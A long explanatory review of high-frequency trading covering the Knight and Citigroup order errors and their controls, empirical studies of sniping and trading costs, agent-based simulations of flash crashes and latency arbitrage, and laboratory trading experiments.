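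Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* quotes the bank blaming the incident on "an individual error". That was the immediate cause, but since 2013 Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped all the orders. Another hard block rejected orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily volume, but only if they bypassed the bank's algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped the whole basket had it applied.

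Eleven days later, Citigroup introduced a hard block in London on baskets above $4 billion. The bank set the limit this high, at about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, because it sometimes has legitimate reasons to trade very large baskets. A limit on the total can therefore catch only extreme errors. For smaller errors, the bank relies on other limits, such as the one on each order in a basket, which it cut from $2 billion to $250 million.

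### The two failures, control by control

| Control | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total size | $2 million for the account, with no power to stop orders | A soft block at $100 million, which the trader overrode |
| Limits on single orders | A price limit that did not cover these orders | Hard blocks that cancelled 58 orders and that the trader could not override |
| Automatic suspension during trading | None in the router | Suspended 242 orders, which monitoring staff had the power to release |
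| Warnings to staff | 97 emails, which nobody acted on | 711 warnings to the trader and 284 alerts to a monitoring desk |
| Time from first orders to stop | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |

Staff at the two firms were slow to stop the errors for different reasons. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions almost at once but did not know how to stop them from growing. At Citigroup, the trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem. The screen showed an $800 million position that would gain from falling prices, but the trader had expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. The trader then needed three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders.

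Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to notice the problem sooner. The staff who normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering desk's staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed it up four hours later.

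In both cases, nobody acted on the warnings in time, and only automatic controls stopped any orders. But automatic controls depend on how people maintain them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. The bank had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, so the control suspended only eight orders.

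An automatic control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug also disabled the check for repeated orders. Four months later, its router sent about 600 orders per second in a single share, over a million in total, until the exchange noticed and the bank cancelled them by hand. Citigroup's monitoring did not detect the orders because the disabled check could not raise an alert. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank tested controls within each system but not how an order passed through several systems.

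Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons.

### The ironies of automation

Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, compare high-frequency trading with aviation. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Because the machine handles the routine work, people get little practice, and they have to take over only when something unusual has gone wrong and the task demands the most skill.

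Watching a system that nearly always works is also difficult. Baxter and Cartlidge note that people struggle to maintain visual attention for more than about 30 minutes when little changes on a screen. Alarms can help, but people learn to dismiss them when many are false. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up without noticing a real problem. The trader explained that such warnings appeared often because of faulty market data.

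Knight's engineers had to work out how code unused for nine years was interacting with a new update while the firm lost an average of $10 million a minute. More practice with the router might have helped, but a rehearsed rule for disconnecting it would have let them stop the losses before they understood the cause. Trading has this advantage over aviation, since a pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in mid-air. Even after disconnecting, though, a firm still holds any positions it has built up, and its customers may be unable to trade.

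Aviation has partly dealt with these problems through recurrent training, strict software testing and limits on how long air traffic controllers spend at their screens. Baxter and Cartlidge acknowledge that shorter shifts would help less in trading, because even an alert person cannot follow individual high-speed trades. Strict testing is also harder in trading, where firms typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks, while new aircraft equipment can take decades to become mandatory.

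Min and Borch (2022) are more pessimistic about preventing accidents. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, they draw on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that automated markets are so complex and closely linked that large accidents are bound to happen at times. They think firms can still reduce the risk by learning from organisations that operate dangerous technology with few accidents. Knight's failure fits the first part of this argument, because the reused flag, the moved counter and the missed server were each harmless without the others. But a simple limit connected to the router could have contained the loss even if nobody had foreseen that combination.

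### Failures that leave no public record

Investigators can find out much more when they have access to a firm's records. Before the SEC published its findings, Baxter and Cartlidge favoured an explanation by Nanex, the market data firm, that Knight had accidentally released test software into the real market. Nanex had inferred this from a real pattern of rapid buying and selling in public trade data, but the explanation was wrong.

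A single failure, even correctly explained, cannot show how well a control works in general. The SEC argued that having a second technician check the update could have prevented Knight's loss. That is plausible, but we would also need to know how many firms do such checks and still have accidents, and how many skip them without having any. If Citigroup's New York limit stopped a similar typing error between 2013 and 2022, the public would probably never have heard of it. We only know that hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the London basket because other orders got through.

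Enforcement cases are also rare. The Citigroup case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. Regulators choose which cases to pursue, and their reports focus on breaches by the firm they are punishing. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticises regulators for often assuming that one firm's failure leads directly to disorder in the market. The reports on Knight and Citigroup contain little about how other firms' programs responded to the unwanted orders, although those responses affected how far prices moved.

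Interviews can uncover some of the failures that never become public. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchange professionals. Two-thirds of the firms trading their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had every exchange and two of the four clearing brokers. The causes showed no clear pattern. One firm had a second incident because somebody introduced a bug while fixing the first.

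The sample was small, and an out-of-control algorithm need not cause serious damage. But the interviews also suggest that firms accept the risk in order to trade faster. Most firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies for this reason, and a few put altered code into use within minutes. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges to catch errors. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect an algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that slowly built up a position, although its staff had heard of such cases.

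## Who gains and who pays in ordinary trading: measurements from real markets

On most days no program fails and no market crashes, and the question is whether investors pay more or less to trade than they would without fast traders. Trading costs fell while computers took over, but the rules changed too, so a simple comparison over time can't answer this. In 2001, for instance, US exchanges began to let share prices move in steps of one cent. Economists therefore look for events that changed the speed of some traders, or the trading of some shares, and left the rest as they were.

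Most of their studies measure the effective spread, which is the distance between the price of a trade and the mid price at that moment. Suppose the best bid is 9.99, the best ask is 10.01, and an investor buys at 10.01. The effective spread is 1 cent, or 10 basis points. If the mid price then rises from 10.00 to 10.006, the market maker who sold the share has kept only 0.4 cents of that cent. In general,

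effective spread = price impact + realised spread.

Here the price impact is 0.6 cents and the realised spread is 0.4 cents. Price impact is high when market makers often trade with traders who know more or react faster, so sniping adds to it.

### Automated quotes in New York

Until 2003, the official market makers of the New York Stock Exchange published the best bid and ask by hand. Software took over for six large, active stocks on 29 January 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, compared stocks that had switched with stocks that had not yet switched. The change attracted more trading programs, which need fresh prices. In the largest fifth of stocks, the number of electronic messages rose by about 50%.

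For large stocks, more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. In a 2007 draft covering 1,082 stocks, Hendershott and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading cut these losses by about 1.2 basis points. The losses had averaged about 2 basis points, out of an effective spread of about 3.6. They found no clear effect for smaller stocks, but most of those switched to automated quotes on the same day, so there was little to compare.

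Market makers kept part of the saving, since the realised spread went up. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to push it down. They suggested that good algorithms took time and money to build, so the few firms that already had them faced little competition at first.

This is strong evidence that automation helped, but weaker evidence about HFT. The economists counted messages without seeing who sent them, so their measure includes the execution algorithms of pension funds. They also assumed that automated quotes affected spreads only by attracting algorithms, although fresher prices may also have helped human traders. They knew the benefit might not last, and in the 2007 draft they warned of an "unproductive arms race" in which the traders who post prices and the traders who pick off stale ones both pay for better algorithms.

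### Prices that are right a few seconds sooner

Fast traders might also help by making prices more accurate. If a fund's large sale pushes a share from 10.00 to 9.97 and the price returns to 10.00 a minute later, the fall was a temporary error. A fall after bad news usually lasts. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) used a statistical model to separate the two kinds of change in Nasdaq data. HFT firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting changes and against temporary errors, both on average and on the most volatile days. In a digest of the study for the CFA Institute, Ang (2015) pointed out that trading against temporary errors lowers long-term investors' costs, because a fund that has to sell then gets a better price.

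The firms did this with orders that traded immediately against other traders' waiting orders. Their own waiting orders tended to lose money to better-informed traders. This makes the result harder to count as a benefit, because when a fast firm buys just before a lasting rise, the price becomes accurate sooner, but whoever sold to the firm sold too cheaply. A successful snipe looks the same, so some of the trades that improve prices in this study may be the same trades that raise market makers' costs in others.

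The value of more accurate prices depends on how soon they would have become accurate without the HFT firms. The firms' trades predicted price changes only over a few seconds. If the news was about to reach everyone, the firms supplied what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge, which is profitable but of little use to society. Their trades against temporary pricing errors are easier to defend, because the fund on the other side of the trade benefits immediately.

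### Market makers who bought speed in Stockholm

In September 2012 the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection, for an extra fee, to firms that already kept computers in its building. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, could see which firms had bought it, so they did not have to guess which firms were fast. The buyers were mainly market makers.

Trading became slightly cheaper. According to Brogaard and colleagues, the effective spread fell by 2.0%, so the average spread on a trade worth 500,000 kronor went from 420 to 412 kronor. The amount an investor could trade without moving the price rose by 8%, from 761,000 to 822,000 kronor. Firms without computers in the exchange's building also benefited.

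The firms that upgraded benefited mainly from better control of their holdings. Protection from sniping mattered less, although they did lose less to better-informed traders. A market maker that has just bought a lot of shares usually lowers its bid to avoid buying more. With a faster connection, it can keep bidding at the best price because it can get out quickly if the price turns. In *Paying for Speed*, its summary of the study, Smith School of Business at Queen's University adds that price impact across the whole market did not change. The faster market makers may therefore have avoided some losses only by leaving them to slower ones.

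Menkveld and Zoican found that spreads widened after the 2010 upgrade on the same group of exchanges. That upgrade made the exchanges themselves faster, for snipers as well as market makers. In 2012, each firm decided whether to pay for more speed, and most of those that did were market makers.

### How to see a race in the exchange's records

None of these studies could observe sniping directly, because an order book records the winner's trade but not the messages from traders who arrived too late. Earlier estimates therefore covered one kind of opportunity at a time. Budish and his colleagues, for example, had valued the race to exploit price gaps between S&P 500 futures and the matching exchange-traded fund at about $75 million a year, but nobody knew how many similar races there were.

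Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this with the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include the exchange's replies to failed attempts. The UK regulator had the legal power to demand these records. The details here come from the 2021 version, in which Aquilina and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

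Suppose a market maker is offering 500 shares at 10.00 when the price of a related futures contract jumps. Firm A's order to buy reaches the exchange first and takes all 500 shares. Firm B's order arrives 7 microseconds later and expires because nothing is left. The market maker's request to cancel arrives after 40 microseconds, and the exchange rejects it as too late. The public record contains only Firm A's trade, so the race can be seen only in the message record, which includes the failed attempts by Firm B and the market maker.

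Aquilina and colleagues counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one of them tried to trade against the waiting orders. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

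For the last condition, they set a time window by adding the time the exchange took to announce the result of the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they saw from any trader, 29 microseconds. A second message that arrived within this window had to be a response to some earlier event. They capped the window at 500 microseconds because over longer periods the second sender might have seen fresh news from elsewhere.

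Chance explains few of these clusters. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day. If messages had arrived at random, it would have had one or two pairs a day within 200 microseconds of each other.

### What the London races cost

| Measure, FTSE 100 shares | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
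| Total time spent in races per share per day | 0.043 seconds |
| Share of trading value that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize per race | About £2, or half of the smallest possible price step |
| Races won by the three most successful firms | About 55% |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The leads were so short that in about 4% of races the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

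The races also differed from the simplest sniping model, in which fast firms do all the market making and snipe one another. In London, orders to trade won about 90% of the races and cancellations won the other 10%. The six leading firms took 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted the orders for only 42% of them. Four of the six were mostly snipers, taking about five times as much as they provided. Slower participants owned most of the orders that were hit, and they tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races that involved them. They probably didn't try more often because they usually learned of the news after their orders had traded.

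Being fast protected market makers surprisingly little. Orders posted by the six leading firms lost an average of 1.7 basis points when they traded in a race, while everyone else's lost 1.9. Outside races, both groups made a small profit from posting orders. These records show that sniping was widespread in London, contrary to Harts, who headed an HFT industry group and called widespread sniping "a myth" in 2016.

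To value a race, Aquilina and colleagues compared the race price with the mid price ten seconds later. A firm that buys at 10.00 when the later mid price is 10.005 has made half a cent per share. Across all 350 shares, the races were worth about £132,000 a day. Divided by the value of all trading, this is a charge of 0.42 basis points. Divided by trading outside races, it is 0.53 basis points, or £53,400 for every £1 billion traded. Investors outside races were paying an effective spread of about 3.2 basis points, so if sniping stopped and market makers passed on the whole saving,

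fall in trading costs = 0.53 / 3.2 ≈ 17%.

Someone who buys £10,000 of shares would save only about 50 pence, but the saving would be noticeable for a fund that trades billions.

In about 12% of races, someone had just posted an unusually attractive order, and fast firms may have been competing to trade with it rather than with an outdated price. An execution algorithm designed to buy quickly might post such a bid on purpose, and its owner would then welcome the race. The larger uncertainty is how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

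| Longest gap allowed between messages | Share of trading in races | Charge on all trading (basis points) | Implied fall in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds on average | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A short window misses races between firms with slightly slower equipment, while a long one may include traders who were responding to the first trade. The main method is a sensible compromise, but even a 3-millisecond window leaves out firms that saw they were too late and sent no message.

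Applying the London charge to share trading worldwide gives about $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This is a rough guess because it assumes that sniping is as common everywhere as in London, although US shares trade on many more exchanges, which creates more price gaps to race for. It also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. The measurements are from 2015, so we can't use them to judge how large the races are today.

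### When rain slowed the fastest traders

In 2011 and 2012, a few trading firms sent futures prices from Chicago to New York by microwave, about 30% faster than the best cable. Other firms could not easily join them because the US authorities limited the number of licences. But when heavy rain or snow disrupted the microwaves, the fast firms had to switch to the cable or stop trading.

Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used heavy rain and snow as a natural experiment. In such weather, shares in New York reacted to Chicago futures prices two milliseconds later than usual, which is exactly the difference between microwave and cable transmission times. When the fastest traders lost this lead, price impact fell by up to 6.7% and investors' trading costs fell by up to 5.2%.

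Bad weather might also affect traders' moods or keep some of them at home, so in a 2016 draft Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the test using only rain in Ohio. All the microwave routes cross Ohio, but few financial firms are based there. The result held. The draft used 15-minute records from 83 weather stations along the route. Showers also come and go within about an hour, so slow changes in the market are unlikely to explain the result.

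The advantage shrank permanently in the winter of 2012–13, when one microwave company began selling the latest prices to anyone who subscribed. Trading costs fell again. Harts took this as support for HFT, since costs fell once the fast technology was widely available. He has a point about this episode, but the same evidence implies that investors had been paying for the exclusive links until then.

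Wider access to fast links may remove some of the cost but leave the races among the firms that have them. Shkilko and Sokolov's results suggest that the damage came from the gap between a few fast traders and everyone else. But in the sniping model, firms with identical equipment still race, and in London even the fastest firms' orders lost money in races.

### What large investors pay

The spread is only a small part of what a large fund pays to trade. Say a fund decides to buy 100,000 shares when the mid price is 10.00, buys them in small pieces, and pays 10.03 on average. The effective spread accounts for half a cent of the 3-cent difference, and the other 2.5 cents come from the price rising while the fund is still buying.

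HFT firms can reduce or increase this rise. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) found that they tend at first to take the other side of a large order, which makes the fund's early purchases cheaper. But a firm that has sold shares to the fund soon wants to buy them back, and it then competes with the fund for the available shares. If the firm also works out that the fund has more to buy, it may buy extra shares to profit from the rise. Economists call this back-running, because the firm trades after it has detected the order.

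A rule change in Canada made it possible to test the overall effect of HFT. It worked like a tax on orders and cancellations, which HFT firms send in large numbers, and their activity fell. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used order records with disguised trader identities to study the effect on large investors. Spreads widened, but the price moved less against large orders, especially those of investors who seemed well informed. In another summary of the same work, they attributed two thirds of HFT firms' competition with large orders to the firms managing their own holdings and one third to back-running.

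Suppose such a rule doubles the effective spread in the example from 0.5 to 1 cent but cuts the price rise from 2.5 to 1.5 cents. The fund now pays 2.5 cents per share instead of 3, while someone buying 100 shares in a single trade pays 1 cent per share instead of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2020) reports the same pattern. Costs rose for small, uninformed trades and fell for large, informed ones.

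So HFT in Canada had been good for small investors and bad for some large ones, and measuring spreads alone would not have revealed the harm to the large ones. It is not obvious which group deserves the lower costs. Many large funds invest the savings of ordinary people, and their research helps make prices accurate. But an informed fund gains partly at the expense of people who sell to it without the information it has. Korajczyk and Murphy therefore describe the Canadian rule as increasing a subsidy from uninformed traders to informed ones.

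### The profits of HFT firms

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) found large and lasting differences in profit between HFT firms in Sweden. Much of the difference came from relative speed, meaning how a firm's delay compared with its rivals', and firms did better after an upgrade that cut their delay. Lasting differences would be surprising if speed were just a cheaper way to make markets, because competition should then gradually push every firm's profits towards the same low level.

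This is what one would expect in an arms race, where only the order of arrival matters, but it doesn't prove waste, because a firm can also beat its rivals by being better at something useful. A faster market maker in Stockholm attracted more business by offering better prices, which benefited investors. Aquilina and colleagues note that the Swedish figures don't measure how much of the profit came from sniping.

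Lasting profits matter for the sniping model, in which new firms enter until all the money from races is spent on speed. If a few firms stay ahead for years, they can keep some of that money. The concentration of winners in London also suggests this. Sniping is also safer than most fast trading. The head of Virtu, a large HFT firm, has said that about 51 to 52% of its trades make money, while about 70% of the London races that ended in a gain or a loss ended in a gain.

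### Why both sides have good evidence

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because each of them changed the speed of different people.

| Event | Whose speed changed | What happened to trading costs |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | Trading programs in general got fresher prices | Fell for large stocks |
| Nordic exchanges, 2010 | The exchange became faster for market makers and snipers alike | Fast market makers' spread rose by 32% |
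| Stockholm, 2012 | Mostly market makers became faster | Fell by 2% |
| Chicago to New York, 2011–12 | Rain slowed the few fastest traders | Fell by up to 5.2% |

Trading costs fell when the people who post prices became faster, or when the people who pick off those prices became slower. Costs rose in the one case where both became faster together. The cases are few, and the earlier German upgrade, which had no effect on most spreads, is an exception. But the pattern agrees with the theory and explains how one study can find HFT helpful and another find it harmful without either being wrong.

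Most of the fall in trading costs took place between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues review. By the end of 2005, the spreads of many large New York stocks had reached one cent and could not fall further. The race to trade in microseconds rather than milliseconds came later, when costs had much less room to fall.

The New York study estimated that a typical increase in algorithmic trading saved 1.2 basis points, some of which market makers kept. The London races cost investors about 0.5 basis points. The figures come from different countries and are twelve years apart, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but automation probably saved investors more than sniping now costs them. That is a good reason not to go back to publishing prices by hand, but it doesn't justify the races, because a market could keep the automation and change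 the rules that make a lead of 5 microseconds worth having.

### Why a cheaper trade is not the same as a better market

Neither number measures society's overall gain or loss. The $4.8 billion estimate is the total prize in the races, which is money that moves from some traders to others. Suppose two firms win £1 million a year by sniping and spend £600,000 of it on microwave towers and engineers. Investors lose £1 million, but society loses only £600,000, because the firms' owners keep the rest. The waste could be anywhere from a small fraction of the prize to all of it, depending on how much firms spend.

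The savings from automation are also partly a transfer, because when spreads narrowed, investors gained some of the money that other people used to earn from those spreads. The gain to society is the labour that computers saved, plus the value of trades that had previously been too expensive to make. That value is hard to measure because researchers rarely see the trades people decided against. Few studies try to estimate the gains from trade, but Shkilko and Sokolov did, and they found that these gains increased once more firms could buy fast data.

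Averages over ordinary days also leave out the rare days when trading goes badly wrong. An investor who trades £1 million of shares a year saves £50 a year if the effective spread falls by half a basis point. In May 2010, some investors' stop-loss orders sold their shares at half their value. If that happened once to £10,000 of her shares, she would lose £5,000, equal to a hundred years of those savings.

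## Laboratory markets and simulations with programmed traders

In an artificial market, a researcher can remove the fast traders and run the same simulated day again. Trading records can't show how 6 May 2010 would have gone without them. The researcher also decides how much each trader values a share, and so can calculate the gains from trade, which is rarely possible in studies of real markets. But the results depend on rules the researcher wrote.

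In agent-based models of markets, every trader is a program that follows its own rules, and prices result from the traders' combined orders. In laboratory markets, people trade for real money, sometimes with or against programs.

### A simulated crash, step by step

In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) simulated a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. Each run lasted 1,200 one-minute sessions, or about three trading days.

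Each slow trader acts every 10 to 40 minutes and uses one of two rules to decide how much to buy (or to sell, if the result is negative):

trend follower's order = 0.04 × (last price − price before that) + random noise

value trader's order = 0.04 × (true value − last price) + random noise

Slow traders tend to switch to whichever rule would have earned more in the last session. They set their limit prices close to the last closing price, and their orders stay in the order book for up to 20 minutes.

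A fast trader acts only when the price changes by more than its own threshold, which lies between 0 and 20%. It then looks at the orders the slow traders have just placed and chooses at random whether to buy or sell. It bases the size of its order on the orders waiting on the other side of the book, and sets its price up to 1% beyond the best price there. At the end of the minute, it cancels whatever has not traded.

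These fast orders use up the waiting orders nearest the market price, which leaves a wide spread between the remaining bids and asks. The price then collapses when most of the active fast traders happen to sell while most slow traders are buying. If buyers and sellers are balanced, the price hardly moves, so a wide spread alone does not cause a crash.

Since the fast traders choose at random, they are most likely to be on the same side when only a few are active. A price change of 1% activates about 5 of the 100, and the chance that at least 4 of them will sell is 19%. A change of 5% activates about 25, and the chance that at least 20 of them will sell is 0.2%. This also explains the recovery, because a large fall activates many fast traders, who divide about evenly between buying and selling.

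Jacob Leal and colleagues counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash if the price recovered within 30 minutes. Over 50 runs, the market with fast traders averaged 8.8 crashes per run, while the market without them had none. The researchers then let the fast traders' unfilled orders stay in the book longer.

| Minutes before fast traders cancel | Crashes per run | Average length (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
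| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

Faster cancellation makes crashes more frequent because fast traders take the slow traders' orders and leave little in the book to replace them. But it makes crashes shorter, since orders at crash prices disappear sooner and no longer hold the price down. Jacob Leal and colleagues therefore warn that a fee on cancellations could have mixed effects. Multiplying the number of crashes by their average length suggests that the effect on frequency is much larger. The market spends about 124 minutes per run in crashes when fast traders cancel after one minute, and about 24 minutes when they cancel after 20.

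### Why a realistic-looking model can still be wrong

The simulated prices share some well-known features of real ones. For example, extreme changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, and volatile periods cluster. But the model also produces these features without any fast traders, so they can't be evidence that it describes fast traders correctly.

A stricter test is calibration, searching for the settings that make a model's output match real data. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) tried this with a slightly modified version of the model and a week of prices for Anglo American shares in Johannesburg. It compared simulated and real prices on five statistics and ran the search 20 times from random starting points. The estimated number of fast traders varied so much between searches that the 95% confidence interval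 for its average ran from about 3,600 to 7,700, and a second search method did no better. If the data were enough to determine this number, the searches should have ended near the same value.

The model was fitted to Johannesburg prices from November 2013. High fees had made HFT largely unprofitable there until late that year, so the market probably had few fast traders, yet the two best-fitting versions of the model each contained more than 5,000. A follow-up paper, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), describes the number of fast traders as a degenerate setting with an erratic effect on the simulated prices. This is a serious problem for a model meant to show what fast traders do.

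The model also produces far too many crashes. Its 8.8 crashes per run amount to almost three a day for a single share. Gao and Mizrach found that only about 0.6% of US shares had an extreme price move on an average day. They used a different definition, but that can hardly explain a several-hundredfold difference. The model also has no crashes without fast traders, but Gao and Mizrach found extreme price moves in the 1990s, before HFT was common.

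Trading records support parts of the model's mechanism. The order book was thin in May 2010, and fast market makers sold while slower traders bought during the Paris price falls that hit many shares at once. But the model has no large long-term seller like the fund in May 2010.

The model also doesn't isolate the effect of speed. No trader in it acts more than once a minute, and the "fast" traders differ from the others mainly in responding to price changes, trading aggressively and seeing the slow traders' orders first, so removing them removes all of these differences at once. The simulation therefore shows one way crashes could arise, but we can't tell from it whether real crashes arise that way.

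### One fast arbitrageur between two exchanges

Simulations can also examine the costs of speed in everyday trading. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) presented a model that Elaine Wah had built with Michael Wellman. One stock trades on two exchanges, and 250 ordinary traders each want to buy or sell one unit. They see prices on their own exchange immediately, but a public feed of the best prices on both exchanges reaches them up to a second late. A single arbitrageur sees both exchanges without delay.

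Suppose someone offers to sell at 105 on the first exchange. A moment later, a buyer on the second exchange is willing to pay 109, but the feed still shows 110 as the best offer anywhere, so the buyer leaves a bid of 109. The arbitrageur buys at 105, sells at 109 and keeps 4.

In 200 runs for each length of delay, Wah and colleagues found that the arbitrageur reduced the total gains from trade, even with its own profit included. Its trading therefore did more than move money from two traders to a third. Spreads also widened, although trades took place up to about 30 milliseconds sooner and prices stayed closer to the share's underlying value.

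Duffin and Cartlidge (2019), in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, repeated the simulation with 1,000 runs per setting and got almost the same results. With long delays, total gains were about 3.0 million without the arbitrageur and 2.8 million with it, roughly 7% less. With a single exchange, they were 2.95 million.

Two poorly connected exchanges did better than one because missing a trade can leave a trader free to make a better one later. Suppose Ann would sell for 90 and Bob would pay 96. Soon afterwards, Carol arrives willing to pay 110, and Dan arrives willing to sell for 104. If Ann sells to Bob at once, they gain 6 between them, and Carol and Dan gain another 6. If Ann and Bob miss each other because they are on different exchanges, Ann can sell to Carol for a total gain of 20. The arbitrageur removes this accidental benefit by connecting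 Ann and Bob immediately.

How common impatient trades like Ann and Bob's are depends on how the ordinary traders behave. In the original model, each trader demands a random profit of at most 2% of the average price and never learns from the market. Duffin and Cartlidge found that with these traders, about 65% of trades on a single exchange involved somebody who could not have traded profitably at the price that balances supply and demand. When they raised the maximum profit traders could demand to 12% or more, splitting the market reduced the gains from trade instead of increasing them.

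They then used traders who adjust the profit they demand to recent prices, and the arbitrageur became helpful. Total gains fell steadily without it as the public feed got slower, but with it they were higher than on a single exchange. Such traders make fewer bad trades, so the main loss probably comes from good trades that traders on different exchanges miss, and the arbitrageur makes up for some of these. Matching orders at intervals had raised total gains in the original model but no longer did so.

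Duffin and Cartlidge plausibly argue that adaptive traders are more realistic. But in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, a later analysis of the original model, the arbitrageur still lowers total gains when ordinary traders choose their best strategies given what others do. Researchers can't easily use trading records to decide between these results, because the records don't show how much people valued the shares they traded. The London message records show how much sniping costs investors, but not whether it leads to worse matches between buyers and sellers.

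### People choosing between market making and sniping

Laboratory markets let researchers observe how people respond to incentives. *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019; journal version 2020) used one to test the sniping model of Budish and colleagues, comparing continuous trading with batch auctions held every three seconds.

In each market, six people played trading firms. They could act as market makers and choose a spread, act as snipers, or stay out. They could also pay a fee to cut their delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. Programs carried out their decisions within milliseconds, so a person's reaction time did not matter. The share's value jumped at random, and simulated investors arrived to trade. The experiment had 24 markets, four for each combination of trading rule and market conditions. Each market lasted eight four-minute periods.

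| Conditions | Trading rule | Market makers | Snipers | Paid for speed | Narrowest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Continuous | 54% | 31% | 56% | 0.23 |
| Calm | Batch | 78% | 21% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Volatile, few investors | Continuous | 30% | 58% | 69% | 0.68 |
| Volatile, few investors | Batch | 79% | 15% | 32% | 0.18 |
| Volatile, more investors | Continuous | 40% | 50% | 69% | 0.71 |
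| Volatile, more investors | Batch | 73% | 14% | 21% | 0.15 |

Under continuous trading, more people sniped, more paid for speed, and investors faced wider spreads. Spending on speed was a waste for the group because everyone could already see the share's value.

The theory correctly predicted the direction of these differences but overestimated their size. It predicted that under continuous trading, one person in six would make the market, the other five would snipe, and all six would pay for speed. In practice, far more people were willing to make markets. The London records also show a less extreme division of roles than the theory predicts.

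Aldrich and López Vargas note that their results apply to real markets only as far as the sniping model does. The experiment shares that model's simplifications, so it supports the theory's account of how firms respond to incentives, but the effects could be quite different in size on a real exchange. The batch auction software also mistakenly favoured earlier orders at the same price. This gave people an extra reason to pay for speed, so it probably doesn't explain why batch auctions did better.

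### People and robots in the same market

Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, put six people in a market with six trading robots. Each trader received a stream of instructions to buy below or sell above a given price, and earned the difference between that price and the one they got. The researchers gave all the robots the same strategy but varied how often they acted.

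In the first experiment, which had seven usable runs, people earned 96% of the profit theoretically available to them when the robots acted every 10 seconds and 91% when the robots acted every 0.1 seconds. The robots earned about the same in both cases. This looked like evidence that fast trading makes markets less efficient.

A second experiment, with 24 people and 23 usable runs, did not confirm the first experiment's result. Together, the traders made about 98% of the available profit at every robot speed. Cartlidge and Cliff attribute the difference mainly to a bug in the earlier robots, which accepted an offer whenever the best bid and ask were within 15% of each other. The corrected threshold was 1%.

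But the bug was also present in the slow robots, and people trading alongside those did well. The losses appeared only when the robots were both faulty and fast. Seven runs are too few to be sure of this, but the pattern is plausible. When a robot makes a bad trade every 10 seconds, people have time to correct the price, but at ten actions per second, the robots' mistakes can dominate the market before anyone reacts.

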